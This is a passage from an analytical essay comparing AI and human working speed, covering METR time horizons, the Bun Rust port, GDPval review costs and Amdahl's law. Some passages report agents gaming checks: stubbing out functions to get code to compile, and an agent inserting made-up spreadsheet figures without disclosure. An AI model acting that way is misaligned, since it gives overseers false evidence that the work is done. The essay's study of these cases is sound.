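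Some smaller or more specialised models are much faster. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) announced a smaller version of the company's coding model that generates more than 1,000 tokens per second on Cerebras wafers. OpenAI said that GPUs still produce the cheapest tokens for general use. In Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, from October 2026, the fastest models were Celeris-1 at 1,521 tokens per second and K2 Horizon at 1,109. K2 Horizon has 375 billion weights but uses only 23 billion of them for any one token, which reduces both the arithmetic and the number of weights the chips have to read. In a large batch, though, different requests use different weights, so the chips still read most of them. Codex-Spark, Celeris-1 and K2 Horizon are not among the most capable models.

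Buyers can also pay to run a leading model faster. In February 2026, Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6, which it described as 2.5 times faster. Willison (2026) reported in *Claude* on launch day that fast mode cost $30 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, six times the usual $5 and $25. An introductory discount halved the fast-mode price for about the first ten days.

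The speedup has stayed the same since then, while the price has fallen. Opus 5 costs $5 and $25 at standard speed and $10 and $50 in fast mode. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 and $40 for standard speed and $16 and $80 for up to 2.5 times that speed. On Opus 5.5, fast mode costs $8 and $40, according to Anthropic's *Fast mode*. Fast mode runs the same model with the same capabilities. It increases output speed but does not similarly shorten the wait for the first token.

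Within months, the price of running a model 2.5 times faster fell from six times the standard price to twice the standard price on Opus 5 and Fable 5.2. By Steinhardt's rule, this speedup should reduce a chip's throughput by a factor of about 1.6, so a doubled price plausibly reflects cost. The original sixfold price looks more like a way to limit demand while capacity was short. OpenAI has charged 2.5 times the normal price to run GPT-5.5 1.5 times faster in its coding tool, so sellers don't price speed by a common formula.

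### What human pace means

Epoch AI and Steinhardt's forecast both use a figure of 380 words per minute. Steinhardt took it from Korba's study of inner speech, the silent talking that people do while they think. People tend to think in fragments, and Korba found a rate of about 380 words per minute counting only the fragments, or about 4,200 if they are expanded into full sentences. Steinhardt chose the lower figure because it was close to other measures he had found, around 300 words per minute for reading and 400 for listening.

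Dean uses the other estimate of human speed, the 10 words per second in *AI 2027*, when he equates 50 times human speed with 500 words per second. He gives no source for the 10-word figure, which is faster than ordinary reading and may simply be a round number.

With three quarters of a word per token, the measured speeds convert as follows.

| Model | Tokens per second | Multiple of 380 words per minute | Multiple of 10 words per second |
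|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, April 2023 | 8 | 1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, highest setting | 45–71 | 5–8 | 3–5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62 | 7 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53–80 | 6–9 | 4–6 |
| Claude Opus 5, fast mode | up to 130–200 | 16–24 | 10–15 |
| GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark | over 1,000 | over 118 | over 75 |
| Celeris-1 | 1,521 | 180 | 114 |

The GPT-4 speed comes from tests for Steinhardt's forecast, and the fast-mode row multiplies the two published speeds of Opus 5 by 2.5. By Steinhardt's own measure, leading models reached the speed he expected for 2030 about four years early. Dean's forecast of 230 tokens per second for early 2027 is still well above the standard speeds, though fast mode on Opus 5 may come close. He was forecasting what a company would run internally on its own chips, so public speeds are only an indirect check.

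The size of the speed advantage depends more on which human activity is used for comparison than on which leading model is chosen. At 53 tokens per second, Opus 5 produces about 2,400 words per minute. This is 15 times the speed of ordinary speech (160 words per minute), 8 times the speed of reading and a little over half the speed of Korba's expanded thought. Steinhardt also doubted the usual conversion of one and a third tokens per word, and thought that one and a half or even two might be more realistic. At two tokens per word, Opus 5 would be about 4 times as fast as a person who thinks 380 words per minute, rather than at least 6 times as fast, as the table shows.

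### Why words per minute is a weak measure

Even an exact figure for human pace would not settle the comparison, because of a larger problem: machines and people do different amounts of work with each word. Models often use more words than they need, but Steinhardt pointed out that they also produce finished code, or arguments with references, which people write far more slowly than they think.

Reasoning tokens add to the uncertainty. A user who sends GPT-6 Astra a question at its highest setting waits about 214 seconds for the first word of the answer, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. At 45 to 71 tokens per second, the model could generate roughly 10,000 to 15,000 reasoning tokens in that time. The next lower setting spends about half as long on each of the firm's test tasks and scores only two points lower, but it generates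 tokens at almost the same speed, so the two settings would look nearly equal in words per minute.

Differences between models can be just as large. Astra and Fable 5.1 have the same list prices per input and output token and run at similar speeds. But in Artificial Analysis' main set of tests, Astra generated 54 million tokens and cost $6.24 per task, while Fable 5.1 generated about 110 million and cost $10.85 per task. Part of the gap could come from different ways of dividing text into tokens, but Fable 5.1 probably also wrote much more to reach its answers.

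A larger model can make up for slower generation if it needs fewer tokens or fewer attempts. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.5, at medium effort, matched the smaller Sonnet 4.5 on a coding test while using 76% fewer output tokens. If so, Opus could generate tokens at a quarter of Sonnet's speed and still finish at about the same time. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested coding agents, Astra used the fewest tokens. Astra cost 2.5 times as much per token as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but in OpenAI's simulations it finished an average computer task in about 40 minutes, compared with about 75 for Sol.

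Tool use limits the benefit of fast generation, because a program or web search takes just as long whether the model writes 50 or 1,000 tokens per second. Communication between the user's computer and the server also takes time. While developing Codex-Spark, OpenAI found that the model's speed was only part of the delay, and cut the overhead of each exchange by 80%.

### Who would pay for more speed

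Gwern argues that today's speeds are far below the limit. In the Cerebras test, Llama 70B finished a small programming task in 1.5 seconds, and he wouldn't be surprised if all the available improvements together cut this to about 10 milliseconds. Some of his proposals reduce the number of tokens, such as designing a programming language that can express a whole program in a few tokens, or training a model to reason in a handful of passes without writing its reasoning out.

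Other proposals would make each pass faster. Developers could shrink the model, merge several of its layers into one, or drop the slowest kinds of layer. Manufacturers could run chips at higher clock rates with stronger cooling, build the weights into the circuits, or compute with light instead of electronics. A system could also try several short lines of reasoning at once and keep the best, or prepare replies to a user's likely answers before the user types.

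Each of these seems possible, and some are already in use. But Gwern's estimate assumes that they can all be combined without ruining the result. He imagines halving the model about a dozen times, which would leave Llama 70B with around 17 million weights, less than a thousandth of its original size. He suggests running ten copies of the small model and picking the best output, which he thinks would make up for a tenfold difference in size. That is only a small part of the reduction, and it requires a reliable way to recognise the best output. His figure of 10 milliseconds is a guess about what physics and engineering may allow, and nobody has yet shown that a model this fast could write the program.

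Gwern wants people to take such speeds seriously because speed can substitute for intelligence. In high-speed trading, a firm that is a nanosecond faster can win most trades. A robot hand with a fast camera can win every game of rock-paper-scissors by seeing what its opponent is about to throw. The first to act wins these contests, but in most other work it matters little whether a program is ready in 10 milliseconds or 100. Gwern himself doubts that anyone will need complicated programs within milliseconds.

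Another argument against very fast models is economic. Many people preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 even though it generated text at less than a third of the speed. As models take on harder problems, buyers may again accept slower answers if they are better, especially when a lot of money is at stake. On this view, the best models could stay within a factor of 10 or 100 of human speed for a long time, and could even be slower than people at some tasks. An operator can also use the same chips to run more copies instead of running each one faster, which is better for work that divides into independent parts.

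The market so far gives some support to this view. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Anthropic as building larger, slower and more expensive models on the bet that customers will pay for quality, and will pay extra if they need speed. Anthropic advises programmers to use fast mode for live debugging and other work where a person is waiting, and standard speed for long tasks the model does on its own. There is therefore often the least reason to pay for speed when a model works with the least human involvement, at least while cost matters more than finishing time.

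An AI company that uses models for its own research might choose differently. Dean expects such companies to value speed and additional copies about equally in 2027 and to lean slightly towards speed in 2028, because each additional copy would add less to a large research effort. This depends on how much of the research has to be done in sequence. If the economy grew fast enough to double within weeks, as some forecasters expect, slow decisions would hold up everything else, so even buyers who prefer quality would have to pay for speed.

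## What working around the clock adds

A machine that never stops runs for 168 hours a week, 4.2 times a 40-hour working week. Over a year the ratio rises to about 4.9, because people take holidays and work roughly 1,800 of the 8,760 hours. Faster chips can increase speed and more chips can run more copies, but no machine can run for more than 168 hours a week, so the gain from working around the clock can't grow in the same way.

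### Shifts and tired people

Employers can also cover every hour with people. Filling one post around the clock takes 4.2 full-time workers, or about five after allowing for holidays. Shifts help when the work is a single chain of dependent steps, because the next person can continue it at five in the afternoon instead of leaving it until morning. They don't make each person produce more, so five people with unrelated jobs get just as much done if they all work in the daytime.

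When people work in shifts to cover a post around the clock, they lose time to handovers. Three eight-hour shifts a day means 21 handovers a week, which take a little over five hours at 15 minutes each. A control-room operator can probably pass on most of what matters in 15 minutes, but someone halfway through a proof may not be able to, because many of the ideas are not yet on paper.

One person working longer hours avoids the handovers but gets tired, reacts more slowly and misses more of their own mistakes. In monotonous jobs, such as watching a screen for rare signals, people usually start to miss more signals within the first half hour, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. If someone doubles their working week to 80 hours, and the extra hours are worth half as much as the first 40, they do the equivalent of 60 normal hours of work. A machine running all 168 hours of the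 week then has an advantage of 2.8 times rather than 2.1. Fatigue matters less in the usual comparison, because a 40-hour week already leaves time for rest.

### How an agent keeps going

A language model by itself writes a reply and stops. Developers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop controlled by a program called a scaffold. The scaffold sends the model a task, and the model replies with a tool request, such as a command to run a test. The scaffold runs the test, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model's output marks the task as finished or the run reaches a limit on tokens or time.

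Nothing in this loop gets tired. The model's weights are the same on the thousandth call as on the first. But the context changes, which is the text the model receives with each call, including the task, its own earlier replies and the results from its tools. A model can only take in a limited amount of text. If the limit were 200,000 tokens, an agent that wrote 50 tokens per second without a break would reach it in 67 minutes and have to start a new context about 150 times a week.

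When the context is nearly full, the scaffold can have the model write a summary and continue from that. The agent can also keep notes in files for later sessions to read. Both are handovers, and this example has seven times as many as a post with three shifts a day. A 2,000-token summary is only 1% as long as the text it replaces. If it omits why an approach failed, the next session may try that approach again.

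### What a time horizon measures

A model's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explicitly rejects the common reading that it is how long the model can work alone. METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, usually by paying professionals to do it. It then runs the agent about six times on each task and fits a curve of success against human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

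An agent's time horizon doesn't depend on how long the agent itself runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. If an agent is four times faster, a task that takes a person 16 hours takes the agent four. An agent with a 16-hour horizon could then attempt 42 such tasks in a week of continuous running, and about half would succeed.

METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because many people or many copies of an agent could share them. An agent with a one-hour horizon can therefore be useful all week if its work comes in small, unrelated pieces, but the horizon becomes a limit when each piece builds on the one before.

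In May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* puts the model's horizon at roughly 16 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the set of tasks it used. To find where a model starts to fail, the set must contain enough tasks that are too hard for it. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes the same problem with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of 12 hours and a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

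The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in these times as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 16-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours. The rate at which horizons double is much more certain, and changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

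After these difficulties, METR published a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. The update added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### The constant-hazard model

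Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple rule for estimating from an agent's 50% horizon how likely it is to finish a task of some other length. He assumed that the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, counted in human time, and that any failure ruins the whole task. Survival analysis, the statistical study of how long things last, calls this per-minute chance of failure the hazard.

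If an agent has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. Doubling the length of the task squares the probability of success. For a task of length *t* and a 50% horizon of *T*:

*probability of success = 2^(−t/T)*

The horizon, *T*, is then a half-life, so the chance of success halves with every additional *T* hours of task length. With *T* at 16 hours, a 40-hour task succeeds 18% of the time and a 168-hour task about 0.07% of the time. On this model, an agent that can run all week would almost never complete a week-long task in which every step has to be right.

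The formula predicts that a model's horizon at 80% success is 0.32 of its 50% horizon, which gives 5.2 hours for Mythos Preview. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives the model's 80% horizon on METR's chart as 4 hours. This is a weak test because the 16-hour estimate of the model's 50% horizon is so uncertain, but other models' 80% horizons are also shorter than predicted. Ord's own example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while the formula predicts about three times.

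Agents therefore fail more often on short tasks than the model allows. Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, the Weibull distribution, which has an extra number *k* for how the hazard changes:

*probability of success = 2^(−(t/T)^k)*

This is the old formula when *k* is 1, and the hazard falls as the task goes on when *k* is below 1. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model, which convinced Ord that the hazard probably isn't constant. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, his February 2026 paper, gives typical values of *k* as about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. With equal 50% horizons, people would therefore do better than agents on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

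METR uses a third curve, the log-logistic, which fits slightly better than the Weibull. Each curve in the table has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, and the log-logistic is set to have an 80% horizon of 4 hours.

| Time a person needs | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 88% | 94% |
| 4 hours | 84% | 74% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 18% | 30% | 29% |
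| 168 hours | 0.07% | 6% | 9% |

The probability of completing the week-long task ranges from less than one in a thousand to almost one in ten, depending on the curve. The longest task with a 99% chance of success also varies. It would take a person 14 minutes under constant hazard, 10 minutes under the log-logistic curve and 50 seconds under the Weibull. Ord considers horizons at this level of reliability deeply uncertain.

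### Whether agents get worse as they go on

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the hazard can seem to fall because tasks differ in difficulty, so the falling curve is not evidence that an agent becomes more reliable after the first few hours of a run. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of 64 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 4 hours. On 16-hour tasks, the agent completes 84% of the easy ones and 6% of the hard ones, or 45% overall. On 64-hour tasks, it completes 50% of the easy ones and almost none of the hard ones, or 25% overall. A single constant hazard that gave 45% at 16 hours would give only 4% at 64 hours. The hazard seems to fall in this example only because nearly all the successes on long tasks are on easy ones.

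Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. If the hazard is constant within each task, two runs of an 8-hour task are together as risky as one run of an equally difficult 16-hour task, but if agents get worse as they go on, the long run is riskier. So Zhao compares how often two runs of the same task both succeed with how often one run succeeds on a task twice as long.

For five leading models in METR's older data, the long run was riskier, which is evidence against a constant or falling hazard. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The test also assumes that runs from different batches are independent and that longer tasks are like shorter ones continued for more time.

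Another possible explanation, from Zhao, is that human time measures difficulty only loosely. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives some evidence for this. It finds that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AIs, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. It is therefore still unclear whether agents have anything like fatigue. If they do, plausible causes are a context full of old material and early mistakes that later steps build on.

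### Tests, checkpoints and retries

All these curves describe an agent that works through a task in one attempt. In practice an operator can divide the work into pieces, test each piece automatically and have the agent redo the ones that fail. Each piece that passes is a checkpoint, so after a later failure the agent has to redo only the work done since the last checkpoint.

Under constant hazard, a piece of length *s* needs 2^(s/T) attempts on average, so the total work is:

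*expected hours = length of the whole task × 2^(s/T)*

If an agent with a 16-hour horizon does the 168-hour task in 16-hour pieces, retries double the work to 336 hours. With one-hour pieces, retries add only 4%. Without checkpoints, the agent would need about 1,450 attempts at the whole task. Dividing the work and testing the pieces can therefore matter much more than a longer horizon.

But this assumes that the tests catch every mistake. A one-hour piece fails about 4% of the time. If the tests catch 90% of those failures, 168 pieces in a row will all be correct 48% of the time. If they catch 99%, that rises to 93%.

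It also assumes that a second attempt's chance of success doesn't depend on the first having failed. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, a single attempt succeeds 50% of the time overall. Three attempts would raise that to 88% if each had an independent 50% chance on every task, but here they raise it only to 63%, because retries don't help on the tasks the agent always fails.

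A few impossible pieces can stop a long run. If 1% of one-hour pieces are impossible for the agent, a 168-piece project has an 82% chance of containing at least one. The agent will then spend the night retrying that piece unless the scaffold can set it aside or call a person.

Some work has no automatic test. In METR's November update, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. An agent could produce such designs all week, but a person would have to read each one to tell whether it was useful.

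### Eleven days on Bun

The port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, is a well-documented long run. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude agents to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, another programming language. He works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, and he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

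Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, which wrote them into a guide for the other agents. After a trial on three files, he started the agents on all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 ran at once. One agent wrote each piece, two others checked it for mistakes, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewing agents saw only the changed code, so the first agent's reasoning could not influence them. With shared files, no agent had to hold the whole project in its context.

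Writing the code took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, and none of it worked at first. The agents then worked through about 16,000 errors that kept the code from compiling. The next step was to pass Bun's own test suite, which makes more than a million checks. The suite is written in neither the original language nor Rust, so it could test the new code. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Eleven days after the start, every test passed on all six platforms and Sumner merged the code. He later reported 19 known regressions (things that had worked before the port and no longer did), all of which had been fixed.

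The tokens would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks the port would have taken three engineers about a year, or 5,400 hours at 1,800 hours each. One engineer works about 63 hours in 11 days, so by his estimate the agents did 86 times as much. Running day and night accounts for a factor of 4.2, and the remaining factor of about 20 comes from having many agents and from each one's speed. However, the comparison depends on one person's guess about how long engineers would have taken, and the agents had an existing program to copy and an unusually thorough set of tests.

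Sumner's hourly record also shows that the agents worked unevenly. They saved code changes in 207 of the 234 hours it covers (88%), but about 3,800 of the 6,502 changes came on one day, 6 May. On 10 May they saved changes in every hour, but only about 55 in total. The count is a rough measure, since one change can be a single line or many thousands.

The agents also seem to have spent a lot of time waiting. They generated 690 million output tokens in 11 days, or about 11 per second for each of 64 agents, while the released Fable 5.1 generates about 62 per second. Either far fewer than 64 agents were running for much of the time, or they spent most of it reading and waiting for tools. Sumner blames some of the delay on a setting he forgot to change, which let one slow search freeze the computer's disk for minutes.

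The agents also needed his supervision. Two minutes into the full translation, they began to interfere with one another's unsaved work, and he had Claude rewrite their instructions. Later they replaced difficult functions with empty ones to get the code to compile, until he added a rule against such workarounds. The computer ran out of disk space and crashed several times. He monitored the work for most of the 11 days, correcting the process rather than the code.

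### How often agents need help

Other projects rarely have such a complete set of tests. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that when its agents worked on its own research, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a follow-up from November, gives success rates for agents working alone. Between March and October, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded alone in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models. People who do monitoring suffer from night shifts and wandering attention, so agents may gain the most there from running around the clock.

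Naam uses this kind of data to argue that METR's time horizons greatly overstate what agents can do alone in real work. He calculates that agents at OpenAI reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after an adjustment in their favour, and that agents at Google reach it only on tasks of about nine minutes. On METR's chart, Mythos Preview reached 80% success on four-hour tasks.

Part of the difference arises because METR times people who are new to a task. Naam cites an estimate that a specialist can be up to ten times faster, which could reduce four hours to 24 minutes. But newer models should have longer horizons than Mythos Preview, and Naam puts the gap between OpenAI's data and the projected horizon at 33-fold, which is more than a tenfold speedup can explain. METR's tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while a researcher's request may be ambiguous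 or impossible.

### What interrupts the work

When an agent needs a decision, it may have to wait for someone to come to work. Suppose it needs an answer after every 12 hours of running, and its supervisor works from nine to five on weekdays. The agent starts at nine on Monday morning, stops at nine in the evening and waits until Tuesday morning. It runs for 60 hours a week instead of 168, which is 1.5 times a 40-hour week instead of 4.2 times. A queue of unrelated tasks would keep the agent busy, but the waiting task would finish no sooner. The supervisor could answer at night, but would lose some sleep.

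METR's evaluations show how much time waiting can add. The roughly 1,000 runs per model should take about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because the software breaks, some tasks need repair, and several people have to check any runs in which the agent may have cheated.

Outages matter less if the agent has saved its work. A service that is down 1% of the time is unavailable for 1.7 hours a week. Providers also often limit how much a customer may use in a given period, which can take away more working time than outages do. If a weekly allowance runs out after two days of continuous work, the agent works 48 hours that week, barely more than a person.

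Each extra hour also costs money. Bun's port used about $625 worth of tokens per hour, day and night. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of tokens a day in October 2026, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000.

Running an agent for longer isn't always worth the money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% of improvement, and that agents stop being cheaper than people at budgets between $0 and $3,300, well below the $10,000 limit. The two best models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, improved the speed by about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were random noise. The human figure is very uncertain, and newer models may do better.

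## How much of the speed reaches the finished work

The most direct way to compare the speed of people and machines is to give both the same task and time them until they finish. This avoids having to estimate how many words per minute a person thinks or how much work a reasoning token does. The measured time also includes false starts and the time an agent spends waiting for its tools, which tokens per second leave out.

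### People and agents on the same tasks

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, using 16 computer tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They estimate that these skills cover most of the daily work in 287 American occupations. Forty-eight professionals from the freelancing site Upwork took part, three for each task. Four agents each did all 16 tasks: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands agent with two different language models.

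The agents took 88.6% less time than the people. The figure is almost the same, 88.3%, on tasks that both completed successfully, so the gap isn't explained by agents giving up early. On those tasks, the agents were 8.5 times as fast.

Part of this difference arises because the agents wrote programs for nearly everything, even design, while people mostly clicked through applications such as Excel and PowerPoint. A person who wrote a script to clean up a spreadsheet would also finish before a colleague who did it by hand, without thinking any faster. People charged $24.79 per task on average, while the OpenHands agent cost $0.94 with one model and $2.39 with the other.

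The agents' success rates were 32.5–49.5% lower than the people's, and some of their failures were hard to notice. One agent couldn't read the amounts on scanned bills, so it put plausible made-up numbers in a spreadsheet without saying so. Another had trouble with the company reports it was given and used different ones from the web. People sometimes did more than the task required. Two of the three who designed a web page made it work on phones and tablets, while every agent's page suited only a laptop.

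In one data analysis task, the Manus agent got stuck looking for the right files. When a person found the files first, the agent did the rest, and the two finished in 68.7% less time than a person working alone. That is 3.2 times as fast, well short of 8.5 times.

About a quarter of the 48 human workflows already involved AI tools. People who gave the AI a single step worked 24.3% faster than those without AI, while people who gave it the whole task were 17.7% slower, largely because they had to check and debug the result. The evidence for the slowdown is weak because it comes from only about three workflows. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the people who handed over the whole task knew less about it to begin with.

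The time allowed also matters. On METR's RE-Bench (2024), a set of machine-learning research tasks, agents did better than human experts when both had little time, but people gained more from extra hours. Newer models can make use of far more time, though people still did better on larger budgets in METR's $10,000 test.

### Time for checking

OpenAI's GDPval test shows how much of an agent's speed remains once somebody has to check the work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations and had other professionals compare the models' work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. On a subset of 220 tasks, the experts reported needing an average of 404 minutes per task. GPT-5 was 90 times faster, taking about four and a half minutes.

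Reviewers spent an average of 109 minutes assessing a piece of work, and they preferred GPT-5's version 39% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues suppose that a professional tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the task from scratch if it isn't good enough. With *w* as the model's win rate:

*expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − w) × person's time*

*4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes*

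The professional finishes only 1.12 times faster than without the model. If they instead keep asking for new versions until one is good enough, they need 2.6 attempts on average, at 113.5 minutes each. This takes 291 minutes in total, which is 1.39 times faster than without the model.

| Model | Win rate | Running time only | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
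| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-4o, the fastest model in the table, is the least useful. Each attempt takes the professional almost two hours to review and saves them from doing the task only one time in eight. An attempt is worth making if the win rate is higher than the time for one attempt divided by the time the professional would need to do the task themselves, a ratio of about 28% here.

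More speed would hardly help. If GPT-5 answered instantly, the gain from one attempt would rise only from 1.12 to 1.14. With a model that answered instantly and always passed, the gain would still be at most 3.7, because review takes 109 minutes. The identity from the first section gives a much higher figure, 35 times a person's output for a speed of 90 and a usable share of 39%, because it leaves out the time people spend finding out which 39% is usable.

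Some of these assumptions understate the speedup from using the models. A result counts as a failure whenever the reviewer prefers the expert's version, even if the model's would have been good enough. When other experts looked at GPT-5's failures, they rated only about 29% of them as bad or catastrophic. If the professional accepted all the other results, trying GPT-5 once would make them about 2.2 times faster. The calculation also leaves out the time spent reviewing human work, although most employers review that too.

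Other assumptions favour the models. METR found that agents fail some tasks every time, so repeated attempts help less than the formula assumes. Patwardhan and colleagues leave out the consequences of catastrophic mistakes, which made up about 3% of the failures. They also gave the models complete instructions, which people at work rarely get, and GPT-5 did worse when the instructions were less than half as long. Today's models would presumably win more often than the ones tested, but that wouldn't make reviewing their work any faster.

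### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made a similar argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. Extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that can run in parallel, so the remaining parts limit how fast the whole program can run. The same reasoning applies to any project in which only some of the work gets faster.

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and machines do 80 days of that work 100 times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 0.8, but the other 20 don't change, so the project takes 20.8 days and finishes 4.8 times faster. Even with infinitely fast machines it would still take 20 days, so the speedup can never exceed a factor of 5.

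In general, let *p* be the share of the original time that the speedup affects and *s* the factor by which that part gets faster. The new time, as a fraction of the old one, is (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*, and the overall speedup *S* is the inverse:

*S = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)*

| Share of the work that gets faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
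| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Once machines do their part 100 times faster, the remaining 20 days of work take up 96% of the project's time. Another hundredfold increase in machine speed would save less than a day. Halving the 20 days would save ten days and raise the overall speedup from 4.8 times to 9.3 times.

The law assumes that the amount of work stays the same. In the GDPval calculation, using a model adds a review that wasn't needed before. The amount of work can also shrink if faster or better thinking makes some of the slow steps unnecessary.

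Amdahl's law limits how quickly a single project can be finished, but its effect on throughput depends on what happens during the slow part. If the 20 days are spent waiting for concrete to set, the machines can start another project every 0.8 days and have 25 waiting at once. They finish 125 projects every 100 days, though each still takes at least 20.8 days. But if the 20 days are a reviewer's working time, one reviewer can finish only five projects in 100 days, however many the machines start.

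### Reviewers at a software company

Software developers usually submit their work as pull requests, sets of changes that a colleague checks before they become part of the main program. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

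The company reached its goal in the tenth month. The average developer completed 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. He and colleagues attribute only part of this rise to AI. They compared how each developer's output changed after starting to use the tools with how colleagues' output changed over the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times what it would otherwise have been. Other methods gave smaller and less certain effects. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the size of its effect is uncertain.

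The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, partly because it had more developers, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI tools reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

There were 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only about 1.7 times as many got a written comment, little more than the growth in the number of reviewers. A typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved many more without comment. If the company had kept commenting on 39% of its pull requests, its output might have grown only about as fast as careful reviewing did.

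Changes labelled as written by AI also took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to completion than other changes of the same size by the same author, although they did not go through more rounds of revision.

The company may not have lost anything by reviewing less. Developers did not reverse a larger share of their changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their data would not show slower damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to maintain. The company also had favourable conditions, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in newer code but by only about 12% in code from before 2022, and the smaller increase could be due to chance.

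Light review is common outside companies too. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI in open-source projects closed without explicit review. Those from people with little stake in the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

### From code to releases

Review is one of several steps between writing a program and getting it to users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the effect of AI at each step for more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

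| Measure of output | Multiple after adopting AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 |

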